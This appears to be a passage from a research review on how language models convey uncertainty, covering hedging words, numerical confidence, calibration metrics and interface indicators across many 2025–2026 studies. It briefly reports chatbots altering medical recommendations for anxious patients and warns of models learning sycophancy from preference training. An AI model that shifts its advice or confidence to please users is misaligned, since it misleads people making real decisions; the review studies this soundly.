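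If the goal is appropriate reliance, correct belief may not be enough. A patient who correctly believes that a lump has a 70% chance of being benign might feel relieved and skip the biopsy. If a model is judged by the patient's behaviour, that is a reason for it to express the same probability as "three in ten such lumps are cancer", which makes the patient more likely to have the biopsy.

The situational view allows the largest changes in how a model expresses doubt. The doctor needs the reason for the doubt in technical terms, and the patient needs to know what happens next. Ulmer and colleagues still want a model to use similar expressions for similarly likely events, so their version does not allow it to tell the patient 90%. Some doctors would make the odds sound better to comfort a frightened patient. A model that copied them would be unfaithful and would leave the patient with a false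 belief.

Models' responses to worried patients don't fit neatly with any of these views. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may or may not need surgery. The researchers gave the chatbots the same facts as a clinician's summary, then as a patient's own account, with or without a sentence of worry at the end. None of the chatbots declined to commit on any case when given the clinician's summary. When the patient was anxious about treatment, Claude Opus 4.6 declined on 13 of the 67 cases, and ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro declined on one each.

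Some of that reluctance is defensible, because a patient's fear of surgery is a reason to discuss whether to have it. Changes in the firm recommendations are harder to justify. Adding anxiety left most of these unchanged, but it moved the others away from the hospital specialists' decision 18 times and towards it 10 times. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the chatbots were changing the advice as well as the wording, which none of the three views supports.

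Chatbots may also give anxious patients fewer numbers. Jackson and colleagues asked four chatbots in March 2025 what risk words such as "rare" and "likely" meant. The odds that a chatbot gave no figure were 4.6 times as high when the question sounded anxious, and 3.3 times as high when the condition was severe.

### When adapting the words becomes manipulation

If the patient is so frightened that "probably benign" sounds like a 50% chance, a model could write "very likely benign" to leave them believing 70%. Most people would read that phrase as about 84%, so if the patient forwards the message to a sister, she gets a false impression. The patient might also object to learning that the model chose its words to manage someone's feelings instead of saying what it had found.

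Band's approach rewards a model most when the reader's forecast matches the truth, so the model gains nothing by making people more hopeful or more fearful than the facts warrant. This defence is only partial, because a model trained on a simulated reader might learn phrases that score well in the simulation but that real people misunderstand. To limit this, Band and colleagues penalise the model for writing too differently from how it wrote before this stage of training. In the patient's case, the model could also convey the same belief more openly by writing "probably benign" and adding "about seven in ten".

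Reliance is a riskier target, because a company can increase it without making its model more accurate. Zhou and colleagues found that a friendly greeting raised it slightly, and they warn that someone could use their findings to build overly persuasive models. Adapting to the user carries a similar danger if the model learns it from users' approval. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences favours confident answers, and that a user's uncertainty can influence the uncertainty a model expresses. A model trained this way may learn to give people the answers they hope for, which researchers call sycophancy.

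### What an auditor could still check

If a model uses "likely" in the same way for everyone, an auditor can check how often the claims it calls likely are true across all of its answers. But when the model chooses its words for each reader, the auditor also has to know who the reader was and how that person understands "likely", which would make it easy to excuse a careless hedge as one tailored to the reader.

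Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, require models that explain risk predictions to describe identical numbers in identical terms. They had nine models describe simulated predictions about subjects including floods, cancer and restaurants, using a fixed scale of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Changing only the subject could affect how well the phrases matched the numbers. The subject mattered less when the researchers supplied summary figures, so that the models didn't have to calculate them from raw samples, but the phrases still matched the numbers poorly.

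A model can be consistent and still adapt to its reader if it first settles on a probability and records it, and only then chooses its words. An auditor could compare the recorded probabilities with what turned out to be true, and separately test whether readers understood the words as intended. The second check would matter as much as the first, because a model could record 70% and a patient could still come away with a very different impression. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), models that reworked clinical text changed how certain it sounded, even when explicitly told to preserve the uncertainty.

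## The view that a model's statements of confidence must be tested before use

Sceptics point out that a language model writes "I'm fairly sure" in the same way as the rest of its answer, by picking likely words. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) puts this most bluntly, arguing that a model asked about its confidence is producing more text and has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". The paper argues for a rival kind of model built around numerical data, which is a reason to stress the weaknesses of language models. Wang and Zhang (2026) warn more mildly, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what the model knows.

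Sceptics want someone to check a model's hedges on questions with known answers before anyone relies on them, much as a weather service would check a new forecaster's record. They say that nothing in a language model's design guarantees a link between "I'm fairly sure" and being right, and that training may favour confident wording whether or not the model is right. Sceptics can hold this view without thinking that hedges are meaningless.

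### Stated confidence as a lossy channel

Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a lossy channel from a model's internal confidence to the text a user sees. "Lossy" means that different levels of internal confidence can produce the same text, so the user can't tell which level produced it.

Suppose a model's internal confidence in four answers is 55%, 70%, 85% and 98%. If it rates all four 9 out of 10, the user can't tell that one is close to a guess and another is almost certain. If it rates them 7, 8, 9 and 10, the ratings keep the right order and the user knows which answer to check first, but they are still too high. Spreading out the scores can therefore improve discrimination without fixing calibration.

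The confidence that small models state can leave out almost all the information they contain about whether their answers are correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The paper calls this a "readout failure" because other research has found useful information about correctness inside such models that doesn't reach the text.

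Zhang's team studied scores from 0 to 10, so their idea applies to hedging words only by extension, but one small experiment in the paper compares the two. The team had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 16 times. A simple majority vote among the answers was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three phrases ("Very confident", "Moderately confident" or "Uncertain") raised this to 75.3%, so the phrases carried some information, but weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it further, to 78.3%.

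*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) challenges the claim that stated confidence is only text. Its experiments suggest that a model forms an estimate of its confidence while writing the answer, before it is asked for a rating, and retrieves that estimate later. The stored estimate also contains information that the token probabilities don't. These findings are still compatible with the lossy-channel view, which holds that information is lost between the estimate and the stated rating, because a model could form a good estimate and still write 9 every time.

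### What a test involves

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a model on held-out examples from the task it will be used for. The tester first checks whether the confidence scores vary. If nearly all of them are 9 or 10, they can't support fine distinctions. The tester then checks whether answers with higher scores are right more often, and whether a change in the prompt's tone raises the scores without strengthening that link. Even if a model passes, the team would use its scores only to rank answers or weight votes, and wouldn't read "8 out of 10" as an 80% chance of being right.

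Some models fail before their stated confidence can be calibrated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also measures how often a model states its confidence in a form that software can read. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) sorts each combination of model and answer format into "Invalid", "Indeterminate" or "Valid" before anyone tries to calibrate it.

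Testing hedges takes more data than testing a single score, because each phrase needs its own examples. If 90 out of 100 test answers containing "I'm certain" are right, the true share could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. A rare phrase might not appear a hundred times even in a large test.

The answer key also has to be right, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave two models 100 trivia questions and inspected all 26 apparent errors by hand. Seven were correct answers that the automatic grading had marked wrong. In one case, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, and the model had correctly answered eight.

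A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. When Meyer's team kept the answers fixed and asked for the model's confidence in different but equivalent words, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. A company that tests one prompt and deploys another has therefore not tested the confidence statements its users will see.

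### The alternatives and what they cost

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges in the answer | Text only | No extra answers, but something has to score the wording |
| Numerical confidence | Text only | A few more words, or a second request |
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities | Almost none |
| Sampling agreement or semantic entropy | Text only, for the simpler versions | Typically 3 to 20 more answers, plus a way to compare them |
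| Indicator added by the interface | Control of the interface | The cost of whichever signal or search lies behind it |

Sampling takes the most computation. With Yona's 20 extra answers per question, answering takes about 21 times as much computation, not counting the second model that compares the answers. Wang and Zhang used only five answers. Token probabilities are produced along with the answer and take almost no extra computation.

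Where a model's token probabilities are available, they can also make its stated confidence finer-grained. A model that writes "90" may have given the first digit a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over these possibilities instead of using only the written number, so two answers with a stated confidence of "90" can get different scores. The method costs about 1.7 times as much as giving the answer alone.

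Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text. On open-ended questions, averaged over four models, the hedges in a single answer had an AUROC of 0.70. Numerical confidence scored between 0.72 and 0.77 depending on the prompt, methods that compared five sampled answers scored between 0.76 and 0.78, and the best methods that combined several signals reached about 0.82. Hedges scored lowest of these, but the gap was modest, and the test scored them with a fixed list of expressions, which may have missed some of what free wording conveys. Averaging the confidence in the hedges over five answers raised the AUROC to 0.79, slightly above every method that only compared the answers with each other.

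Alternatives to stated confidence, such as sampling extra answers and checking whether they agree, can also fail. In Meyer's study, three extra answers all repeated the original mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.79 for the other, while the number stated with the answer scored 0.96 and 0.94. With so few errors, and only four possible agreement scores, this doesn't establish that stated numbers are generally better, but it does show that sampling also has to be tested before use.

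Both approaches may be inadequate for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using tools. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models over tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

### Indicators added by the interface

A chatbot's designers can also display confidence or sources outside the model's own sentences. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to these displays. The team, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

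Each participant in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering the snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Below the answer, participants saw one of the following:

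- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons, with the answer itself worded to sound confident or doubtful
- nothing

The researchers chose the confidence levels themselves and paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers. The experiment therefore measured how people react to a confidence indicator, and could not show whether a real one would be accurate.

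The stated confidence had only a small effect on people's ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 on average and those shown with low confidence at 3.62, which is still well above the middle of the scale. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. Trust ratings also differed a little between indicators, with the simple labels and the source icons rated higher than the percentages, but often no indicator did clearly better than showing nothing.

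The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, correctness had a very large effect on trust, while the type of indicator had no detectable effect. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Overall, trust fell further among those who had seen high confidence.

The effects may have been small partly because participants looked at a single static screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the indicator. The study also measured opinions rather than reliance.

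In the interviews, some people took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

A model's confidence still needs testing when it appears in a label instead of in the sentence. An "85%" under the answer has to come from some signal, and users may misread it even if the signal is good. Sources at least give people something to check outside the model. In the survey, people said they reviewed sources more often than they asked a chatbot for a confidence rating. But interviewees said they might not open the links when in a hurry, and some had followed links to websites that didn't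 exist.

### The defence of hedging

Tao and colleagues agree that most models hedge poorly but argue that this is largely because nobody asks them to hedge well. Hedges can be read without access to the model's probabilities or repeated answers to the same question, and people already use them in conversation. If a prompt can make hedges informative, they may be the most practical signal of confidence available.

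To test this, the team needed a cheap way to score wording, so they used the small model they had trained on human ratings. They had tested it on the 1,622 expressions that still had at least three ratings after data cleaning. The model scored the answers to all of SimpleQA, a set of test questions, in 1.3 seconds at almost no cost. GPT-5 with Yona's prompt took more than ten minutes to do the same and cost about $3.

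The main experiment covered ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. A plain prompt asked for a one-sentence answer. A second prompt added that the model should convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging" its answer. The team compared both with numerical confidence and with a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Eight of the models have results for all four signals on SimpleQA, and their averages are:

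| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, plain prompt | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Wording, prompt to hedge | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Numerical confidence | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Variation in repeated answers | 0.37 | 0.73 |

With the plain prompt, the wording barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding one sentence to the prompt made the wording as good as numerical confidence at separating them, and better calibrated, though it remained worse than repeated sampling. An expected calibration error of 0.42 is still very poor, even on questions chosen to be hard.

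The team compared the signals for three models on two easier sets of questions. The hedges were better calibrated than the numbers in all six comparisons, but the numbers had a higher AUROC in five. Extra refusals can raise AUROC, so they may account for part of the prompt's improvement in that score.

These results don't contradict Yona's finding that prompting left faithfulness low, because Tao's team compared hedges with the right answers rather than with the model's internal confidence.

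Ordinary users are unlikely to add an instruction about hedging, so Tao's team also tried to train a model to hedge without one. They sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate its uncertainty, then trained it on sentences that expressed the matching level of doubt. With the plain prompt, its AUROC on questions from Google Search rose from 0.50 to 0.73, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On SimpleQA the gains were smaller, with an AUROC of 0.58 after training. The method needs sampling only to build the training data, so the trained model hedges without extra computation.

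### What both sides accept

Tao and colleagues write that hedges are "not inherently reliable", and Zhang and colleagues accept that stated confidence can be useful once someone has validated it. Tao's team want to improve the wording, while Zhang's would also look for cases where the wording doesn't match the model's internal signals.

Tao's results are a good argument for testing. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge raised the AUROC of its wording from 0.62 to 0.82, the best hedging result among the ten models. The same instruction raised the score of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, only from 0.50 to 0.53. Both were leading models in 2025, and a reader could not have told from their hedged answers which model's hedges to trust. Ordinary users can't test a model on hundreds of questions with known answers, so the companies that build and deploy the models have to do it, and repeat it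 whenever the model or the prompt changes.

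## Whether a hedge means the same thing from task to task

A company that has tested its chatbot's hedges on one task can apply the results to another only if the hedges mean the same thing in both. Suppose the chatbot's answers containing "probably" are right 70% of the time on geography questions and 95% of the time on biology questions. The company then has to test biology and every other subject, such as tax law, separately. Users also have to learn from experience how far to trust "probably" in each subject.

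A hedge can have a stable meaning that differs from the one people give it. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was about 90% sure, new users would misread it, but they could get used to the habit, or the company could translate the word for them. On a measure based on how people read hedges, such as Yona's faithfulness score, this model may score as low as one that picks its hedges at random. Liu and Cohan therefore tested whether models have a consistent vocabulary of their own.

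### The confidence behind a marker

Their measure, marker internal confidence, is a simple average for each marker on each dataset:

marker internal confidence = total internal confidence of the sentences containing the marker ÷ number of those sentences

Internal confidence here is sampling agreement, estimated as 1 minus the fraction of 20 extra answers to the question that contradict the sentence, so a high score means few contradictions. An answer counts as half a contradiction when the model that compares the answers can't tell whether it contradicts the sentence. The paper at one point mistakenly describes internal confidence as the fraction of contradictory answers.

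Suppose a model writes "I think" in four answers about obscure films, with internal confidences of 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65. The marker internal confidence of "I think" on this dataset is the average of these, 0.55. In four answers about school science, the model writes "I think" with internal confidences of 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.00, which average 0.95. The model therefore uses the same hedge when it is nearly guessing about films as when it is nearly certain about science.

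Real differences can be even larger. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets, and these are some of the values for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba:

| Marker | SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | PopQA (often obscure people and works) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
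| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

A model's internal confidence when it hedges usually depends more on the dataset than on the hedging word. It is much higher when the model says "possibly" on a science question than when it says "probably" on a SimpleQA question. "Probably" and "likely" are almost interchangeable, and on SimpleQA "might" comes with slightly higher confidence than either.

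The words still carry some meaning, though. Of the six markers Liu and Cohan list for this model, "possibly" has the lowest or joint lowest value on nine of the eleven datasets. A user who took "possibly" as weaker than "probably" on the same kind of question would usually be right.

### Stable within a task, less so across tasks

Liu and Cohan summarise each model with seven measures, two of which are errors. The error within a task measures how far a marker's average internal confidence in one part of a dataset is from the internal confidence of individual sentences in another part. The error across tasks compares the average from one dataset with sentences from a different dataset. Suppose the invented model uses "I think" in two new science answers, with internal confidences of 0.90 and 1.00. The science average of 0.95 is off by 0.05 each time, so the error within the task is 0.05. The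 film average of 0.55 is off by 0.35 and 0.45, so the error across tasks is the average of the two, 0.40.

Two more measures use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The first compares a single marker's averages across datasets, and a low value means that the marker keeps its meaning. For "I think", with averages of 0.55 and 0.95, the value is 0.20 ÷ 0.75 = 0.27. The second compares different markers within one dataset, where a high value is better because it means that the model uses different words for different levels of confidence.

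A rank correlation tests whether markers keep their order even when their values shift. It is 1 if the order is the same in two datasets, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last two measures show whether a marker's value rises and falls across datasets with the model's accuracy or with its faithfulness.

Some of the results were:

| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Spread between markers | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without plain statements |
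|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

All 13 models had a higher error across tasks than within them, and GPT-5's error more than doubled. The increase is more informative than either figure alone, because individual sentences vary around a marker's average and would produce some error even if that average never changed. Qwen3-32B's increase looks small beside the jumps in the earlier table because the error is an average over all pairs of datasets, and its "probably" had a value of 0.87 or more on seven of the eleven datasets.

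A low error doesn't show that a vocabulary is useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the lowest errors across tasks, but very little spread between its markers. If all of a model's hedges go with nearly the same confidence, someone can predict that confidence accurately without knowing which hedge it chose. The spread was low for every model, between 0.08 and 0.29, even though the internal confidence of individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a task.

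The rank correlations look more encouraging, with 11 of the 13 models at 0.68 or above. But much of the agreement between datasets comes from plain statements, which Liu and Cohan count as a marker. Suppose a model's markers run from most to least confident as plain statement, "probably", "I think", "maybe" on one dataset, and as plain statement, "I think", "maybe", "probably" on another. The rank correlation is 0.4. Without the plain statements it is −0.5, because "probably" moves from first to last among the three hedges.

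When Liu and Cohan removed plain statements from the real data, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.68 to 0.80, so at least one model seems to keep its hedges in a fairly stable order. For most of the others, the difference between hedging and not hedging carries over best from task to task.

Rare phrases don't explain these results. The main analysis included only markers that a model used at least ten times on a task, and the pattern was similar when the researchers raised the minimum to 100. Larger models tended to have lower errors, but their markers were also closer together. Telling four of the models that they had "excellent self-awareness" of their confidence didn't reduce their errors, and it pushed their markers closer together.

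### Two reasons the averages might move

These results don't prove that models redefine their words for each task. Suppose a model always follows one rule, writing "I think" whenever its internal confidence is between 0.5 and 1. Its confidence in most of those answers will be near 0.5 on hard questions and near 1 on easy ones. The average confidence for "I think" will then be much higher on the easy questions, although the rule hasn't changed.

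The data fit this explanation fairly well. For eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a marker's value and the model's accuracy on the dataset was 0.6 or higher, so the values tended to be higher on easier datasets. Still, an "I think" that covers half the scale means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the question was. If the model used "I think" only for confidences between 0.6 and 0.7, the marker's average value could not differ by more than 0.1 between datasets.

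The prompt may also have contributed. It told the models to convey their uncertainty "by precisely hedging" each answer, with at most one marker per sentence. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, even though its internal confidence was 1.00. The models could still answer plainly, and sometimes did, but some of the high confidence values for hedges on easy questions probably come from hedges the models added only because the prompt asked for them. The study therefore describes how models hedge on request, and their spontaneous hedges might be rarer and more meaningful.

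### Tying markers to accuracy

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study led by a different Liu, defined a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that are correct. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 160 are right, the marker's confidence is 80%.

The two definitions can give different results for the same marker. A model might write "fairly certain" only when its internal confidence is about 0.8, whatever the task, but the answers it marks this way might be right 80% of the time in geography and 50% in law. The marker would be stable by Liu and Cohan's measure but not by the 2025 measure. The first definition suits someone who wants hedges to match the model's internal confidence, and the second someone deciding whether to act on an answer.

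The 2025 study covered seven models and seven datasets, including mathematics, medicine and law. When the researchers used each marker's accuracy on one part of a dataset to predict its accuracy on another part, the average calibration error was 8.2%. When they predicted its accuracy on a different dataset, the error rose to 17.7%. The rank correlation between datasets averaged only 0.21, well below most of Liu and Cohan's figures. It may be lower because the 2025 prompt asked for a marker in every answer, which would have left fewer plain statements to keep the ranking stable.

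With only ten examples of a marker, chance alone could distort the ranking. The team checked this by requiring at least 50 or 100 examples per marker, and the average rank correlation stayed between 0.21 and 0.23.

The team also asked the models for numerical confidence, which had an average error of 16.6%. Within a dataset, the markers had a much lower error, but the comparison favours them because the researchers used questions with known answers to work out what level of confidence each marker stood for and did not correct the numbers in the same way. On a new dataset, the markers had a slightly higher error than the uncorrected numbers.

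A "task" in these studies can also cover many kinds of questions. Even within one dataset, the error was 16.0% on MMLU, which mixes many academic subjects, and 14.4% on StrategyQA, which is also mixed, but only 6.3% on medical questions and 6.7% on school mathematics. Difficulty matters within a subject too. Between an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems, the rank correlation was 0.38 for one small model and 0.26 for another. A company that tests hedges on customer questions in general may therefore get an average that fits few of them.

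One of the team's complaints is less convincing. They expected a good vocabulary to include markers with an accuracy near 0%, and found a marker below 10% in only four of 49 combinations of model and dataset. But all the questions were yes-or-no or multiple choice. A model guessing on a yes-or-no question should be right half the time, so an honest "I have no idea" would have an accuracy of about 50%.

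### Translating a model's vocabulary

If a model uses hedges consistently within a task, someone can write a dictionary of what they mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built one automatically. Their method gives each marker a value between 0 and 1, averages the values of the markers in an answer, and adjusts them until the averages best predict which answers are right. It also pulls similarly worded markers towards similar values, so that evidence about a common phrase helps set the value of a rare one.

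In the resulting dictionary for GPT-4o on SciQ, "I think" has a value of 0.71 and "very likely" only 0.36, whereas the human ratings the team compiled give 0.63 and 0.85. "Likely" has a value of exactly 0. Since the values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, the scale has probably been stretched, and 0 is just its lowest value rather than a sign that every "likely" answer was wrong. The order is more informative than the figures, and it suggests that GPT-4o's answers to these questions were more often correct when it said "I think" than when it said "very likely".

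Hedging markers were a better signal when scored by learned values than by their human meanings. On school mathematics, the human meanings gave GPT-4o's markers an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance, and the learned values raised it to about 0.6, which is still weak. Dictionaries learned from one model's SciQ answers also worked reasonably well on other models' SciQ answers, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72, so models seem to share some of their odd usage. That test used only one task, however, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that markers' meanings vary between domains, which limits how far a single dictionary can generalise.

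### Putting a given probability into words

A hedge can go wrong because the model misjudges its own confidence or because it chooses a poor word for it. The experiment by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tests only the choice of words, by supplying the probabilities. Nine models received 100 simulated estimates of an event's probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and chose one of seven phrases to describe how likely the event was. They chose a second phrase, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", to describe how much the estimates could be trusted. The six settings were floods, cancer, a severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurant recommendations and hikes to see the northern lights.

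The researchers gave each model separate scores for how consistently it repeated its phrases and how well it chose them. To measure consistency, they gave the model the same prompt ten times and calculated the share of pairs of answers that matched. If a model writes "likely" nine times and "very likely" once, 36 of the 45 pairs match, for a consistency of 0.8. Their calibration score, which differs from the usual meaning of the term, is higher when stronger phrases go with higher numbers and lower when the model leaves some phrases unused. A model that wrote "likely" every time would have perfect consistency and a calibration score of 0.

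| Model | Likelihood: consistency | Likelihood: calibration | Certainty: consistency | Certainty: calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

When asked the same question again, DeepSeek-R1 7B almost always used the same phrase for likelihood, but the phrase had little to do with the actual probability. Qwen3-32B was less consistent, but its phrases matched the probabilities much better. A company that asks a chatbot the same question ten times and gets the same hedge each time therefore can't tell from this whether the hedge is appropriate.

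For likelihood, GPT-5.4 used one phrase for each level of probability, and its phrases were off by an average of only 8 percentage points from the midpoints of ranges that experts recommend. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. A model can evidently describe probabilities it is given in consistent and sensible words. The instability in Liu and Cohan's study may therefore come more from how models judge their own confidence than from their choice of words, although that study tested the older GPT-5 and let it phrase its hedges freely.

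The low scores for certainty are harder to interpret. Even the least certain predictions in the test were fairly precise, with a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points. A model that never called them "completely uncertain" was arguably right, but it lost marks for not using the phrase. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 under a different measure of the predictions' uncertainty. The researchers suggest that some of the models' caution may be appropriate.

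The setting affected consistency and calibration for most models, but no setting improved or worsened the results for every model. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 made most models less consistent and slightly better calibrated. With more random sampling, a model uses phrases it would otherwise neglect, so it covers more of the scale, but it also describes the same numbers in different ways. GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected by either the setting or the temperature.

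### Consequences for the views of hedging

Low faithfulness scores are unlikely to be fully explained by people misreading what models mean by their hedges. Liu and Cohan's results show that the hedges separate levels of confidence poorly even when interpreted according to each model's own usage. Still, most models do distinguish between hedging and not hedging, and the larger ones show several clusters of marker values within a task, so a model might faithfully convey a few broad levels of confidence even if it can't convey ten.

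Band's team focuses on the forecast a reader makes, and the reader sees the question as well as the hedge. Someone who knows that a science question is easy can give "probably" more weight than they would on an obscure question about a film. But people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the subject, so they may misjudge how hard the question is.

The situational view allows hedges to vary for a good reason, such as tact or caution, which might lead a model to describe the same probability differently for cancer than for restaurants. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues looked for such a pattern by grouping their settings by how much was at stake and whether the event affected one person or many. Neither had a systematic effect on how well the phrases matched the numbers. Ulmer's team want users to be able to learn what a model means by its words, as they do with a colleague. That is difficult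 if the meaning changes when the same user moves from science to film history.

The sceptics' demand for testing gains the most support, since the calibration error in the 2025 study roughly doubled on a new dataset. The signals that sceptics would use instead of hedges have the same problem. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tests corrections that turn token probabilities into calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. Corrections fitted on an easier set of problems improved calibration on a harder set, but those fitted on the harder set generally worsened it on the easier one. Applying one model's correction to another model could also severely damage calibration, so the paper recommends calibration data that match both the model and the difficulty of the questions.

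## Whether hedging marks uncertain and wrong answers

A chatbot may fail to hedge the answers that need it, even if its hedges mean the same thing on every subject. Researchers test for this by comparing the model's stated confidence either with its internal confidence or with whether its answers are right. The two comparisons can disagree because a model whose stated confidence matches its internal confidence can still hedge a right answer or state a wrong one plainly.

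### Stated confidence and internal confidence

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of confidence in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of their tasks had fixed answer options, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or picking out a humorous misspelling of a film title. The other two required free text. The models rated their answers from 0 to 10, so the results may differ for hedging words. Most of the models are also small by current standards.

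On the tasks with fixed options, the correlation between the rating and internal confidence averaged 0.135 across single answers, so internal confidence accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the ratings.

The correlation was much higher, 0.483, when the team averaged both kinds of confidence over each setting (one model with one task and one prompt) and compared the averages. An invented example shows how both figures can hold. A model has internal confidences of 80%, 90% and 100% on three easy questions and rates its answers 9, 8 and 9. On three hard questions, its internal confidences are 40%, 50% and 60% and its ratings are 7, 6 and 7. The average rating falls from 8.7 to 6.7 as average internal confidence falls from 90% to 50%. Within each set of three, however, the correlation is zero, so the ratings don't help someone pick out the least certain answer to double-check.

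Even the 0.483 overstates the correlation for chatbots. About half the models were base models, which have had no instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on both kinds of confidence, so pooling the two groups creates a correlation that needn't exist within either. The correlation between averages was 0.26 among base models and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models, the kind people chat with.

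The link is weak partly because ratings bunch near the top of the scale, which hides differences in internal confidence. Between two generations of Qwen's 14-billion-parameter base model, the standard deviation of the ratings fell from 1.23 points to 0.71, and across the Qwen family the correlation with internal confidence fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the ratings spread out slightly and the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.13. Other things also changed between these versions, so the changes in spread may not have caused the changes in correlation.

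Internal confidence can also vary too little for any rating to follow. In the larger instruction-tuned models, the probability of the chosen option was often close to 1. A low correlation in these models therefore doesn't come only from poor ratings.

### What instruction tuning and praise changed

Zhang's team also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions:

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
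|---|---|---|
| Correlation with internal confidence, single answers | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The small gain in correlation could be due to chance. The loss of calibration is too large for that.

Instruction tuning looked better on one of the free-text tasks, a set of trivia questions. Across ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models, the correlation between the ratings and semantic entropy averaged 0.19 before instruction tuning and about 0.40 after. On the other task, a series of questions about a passage, it was close to zero both before and after. The trivia result matters because Yona and colleagues have short factual questions in mind when they ask for faithful hedges. But the team averaged the ratings of five answers to each question, which removes some of the noise that a user with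 one answer would face.

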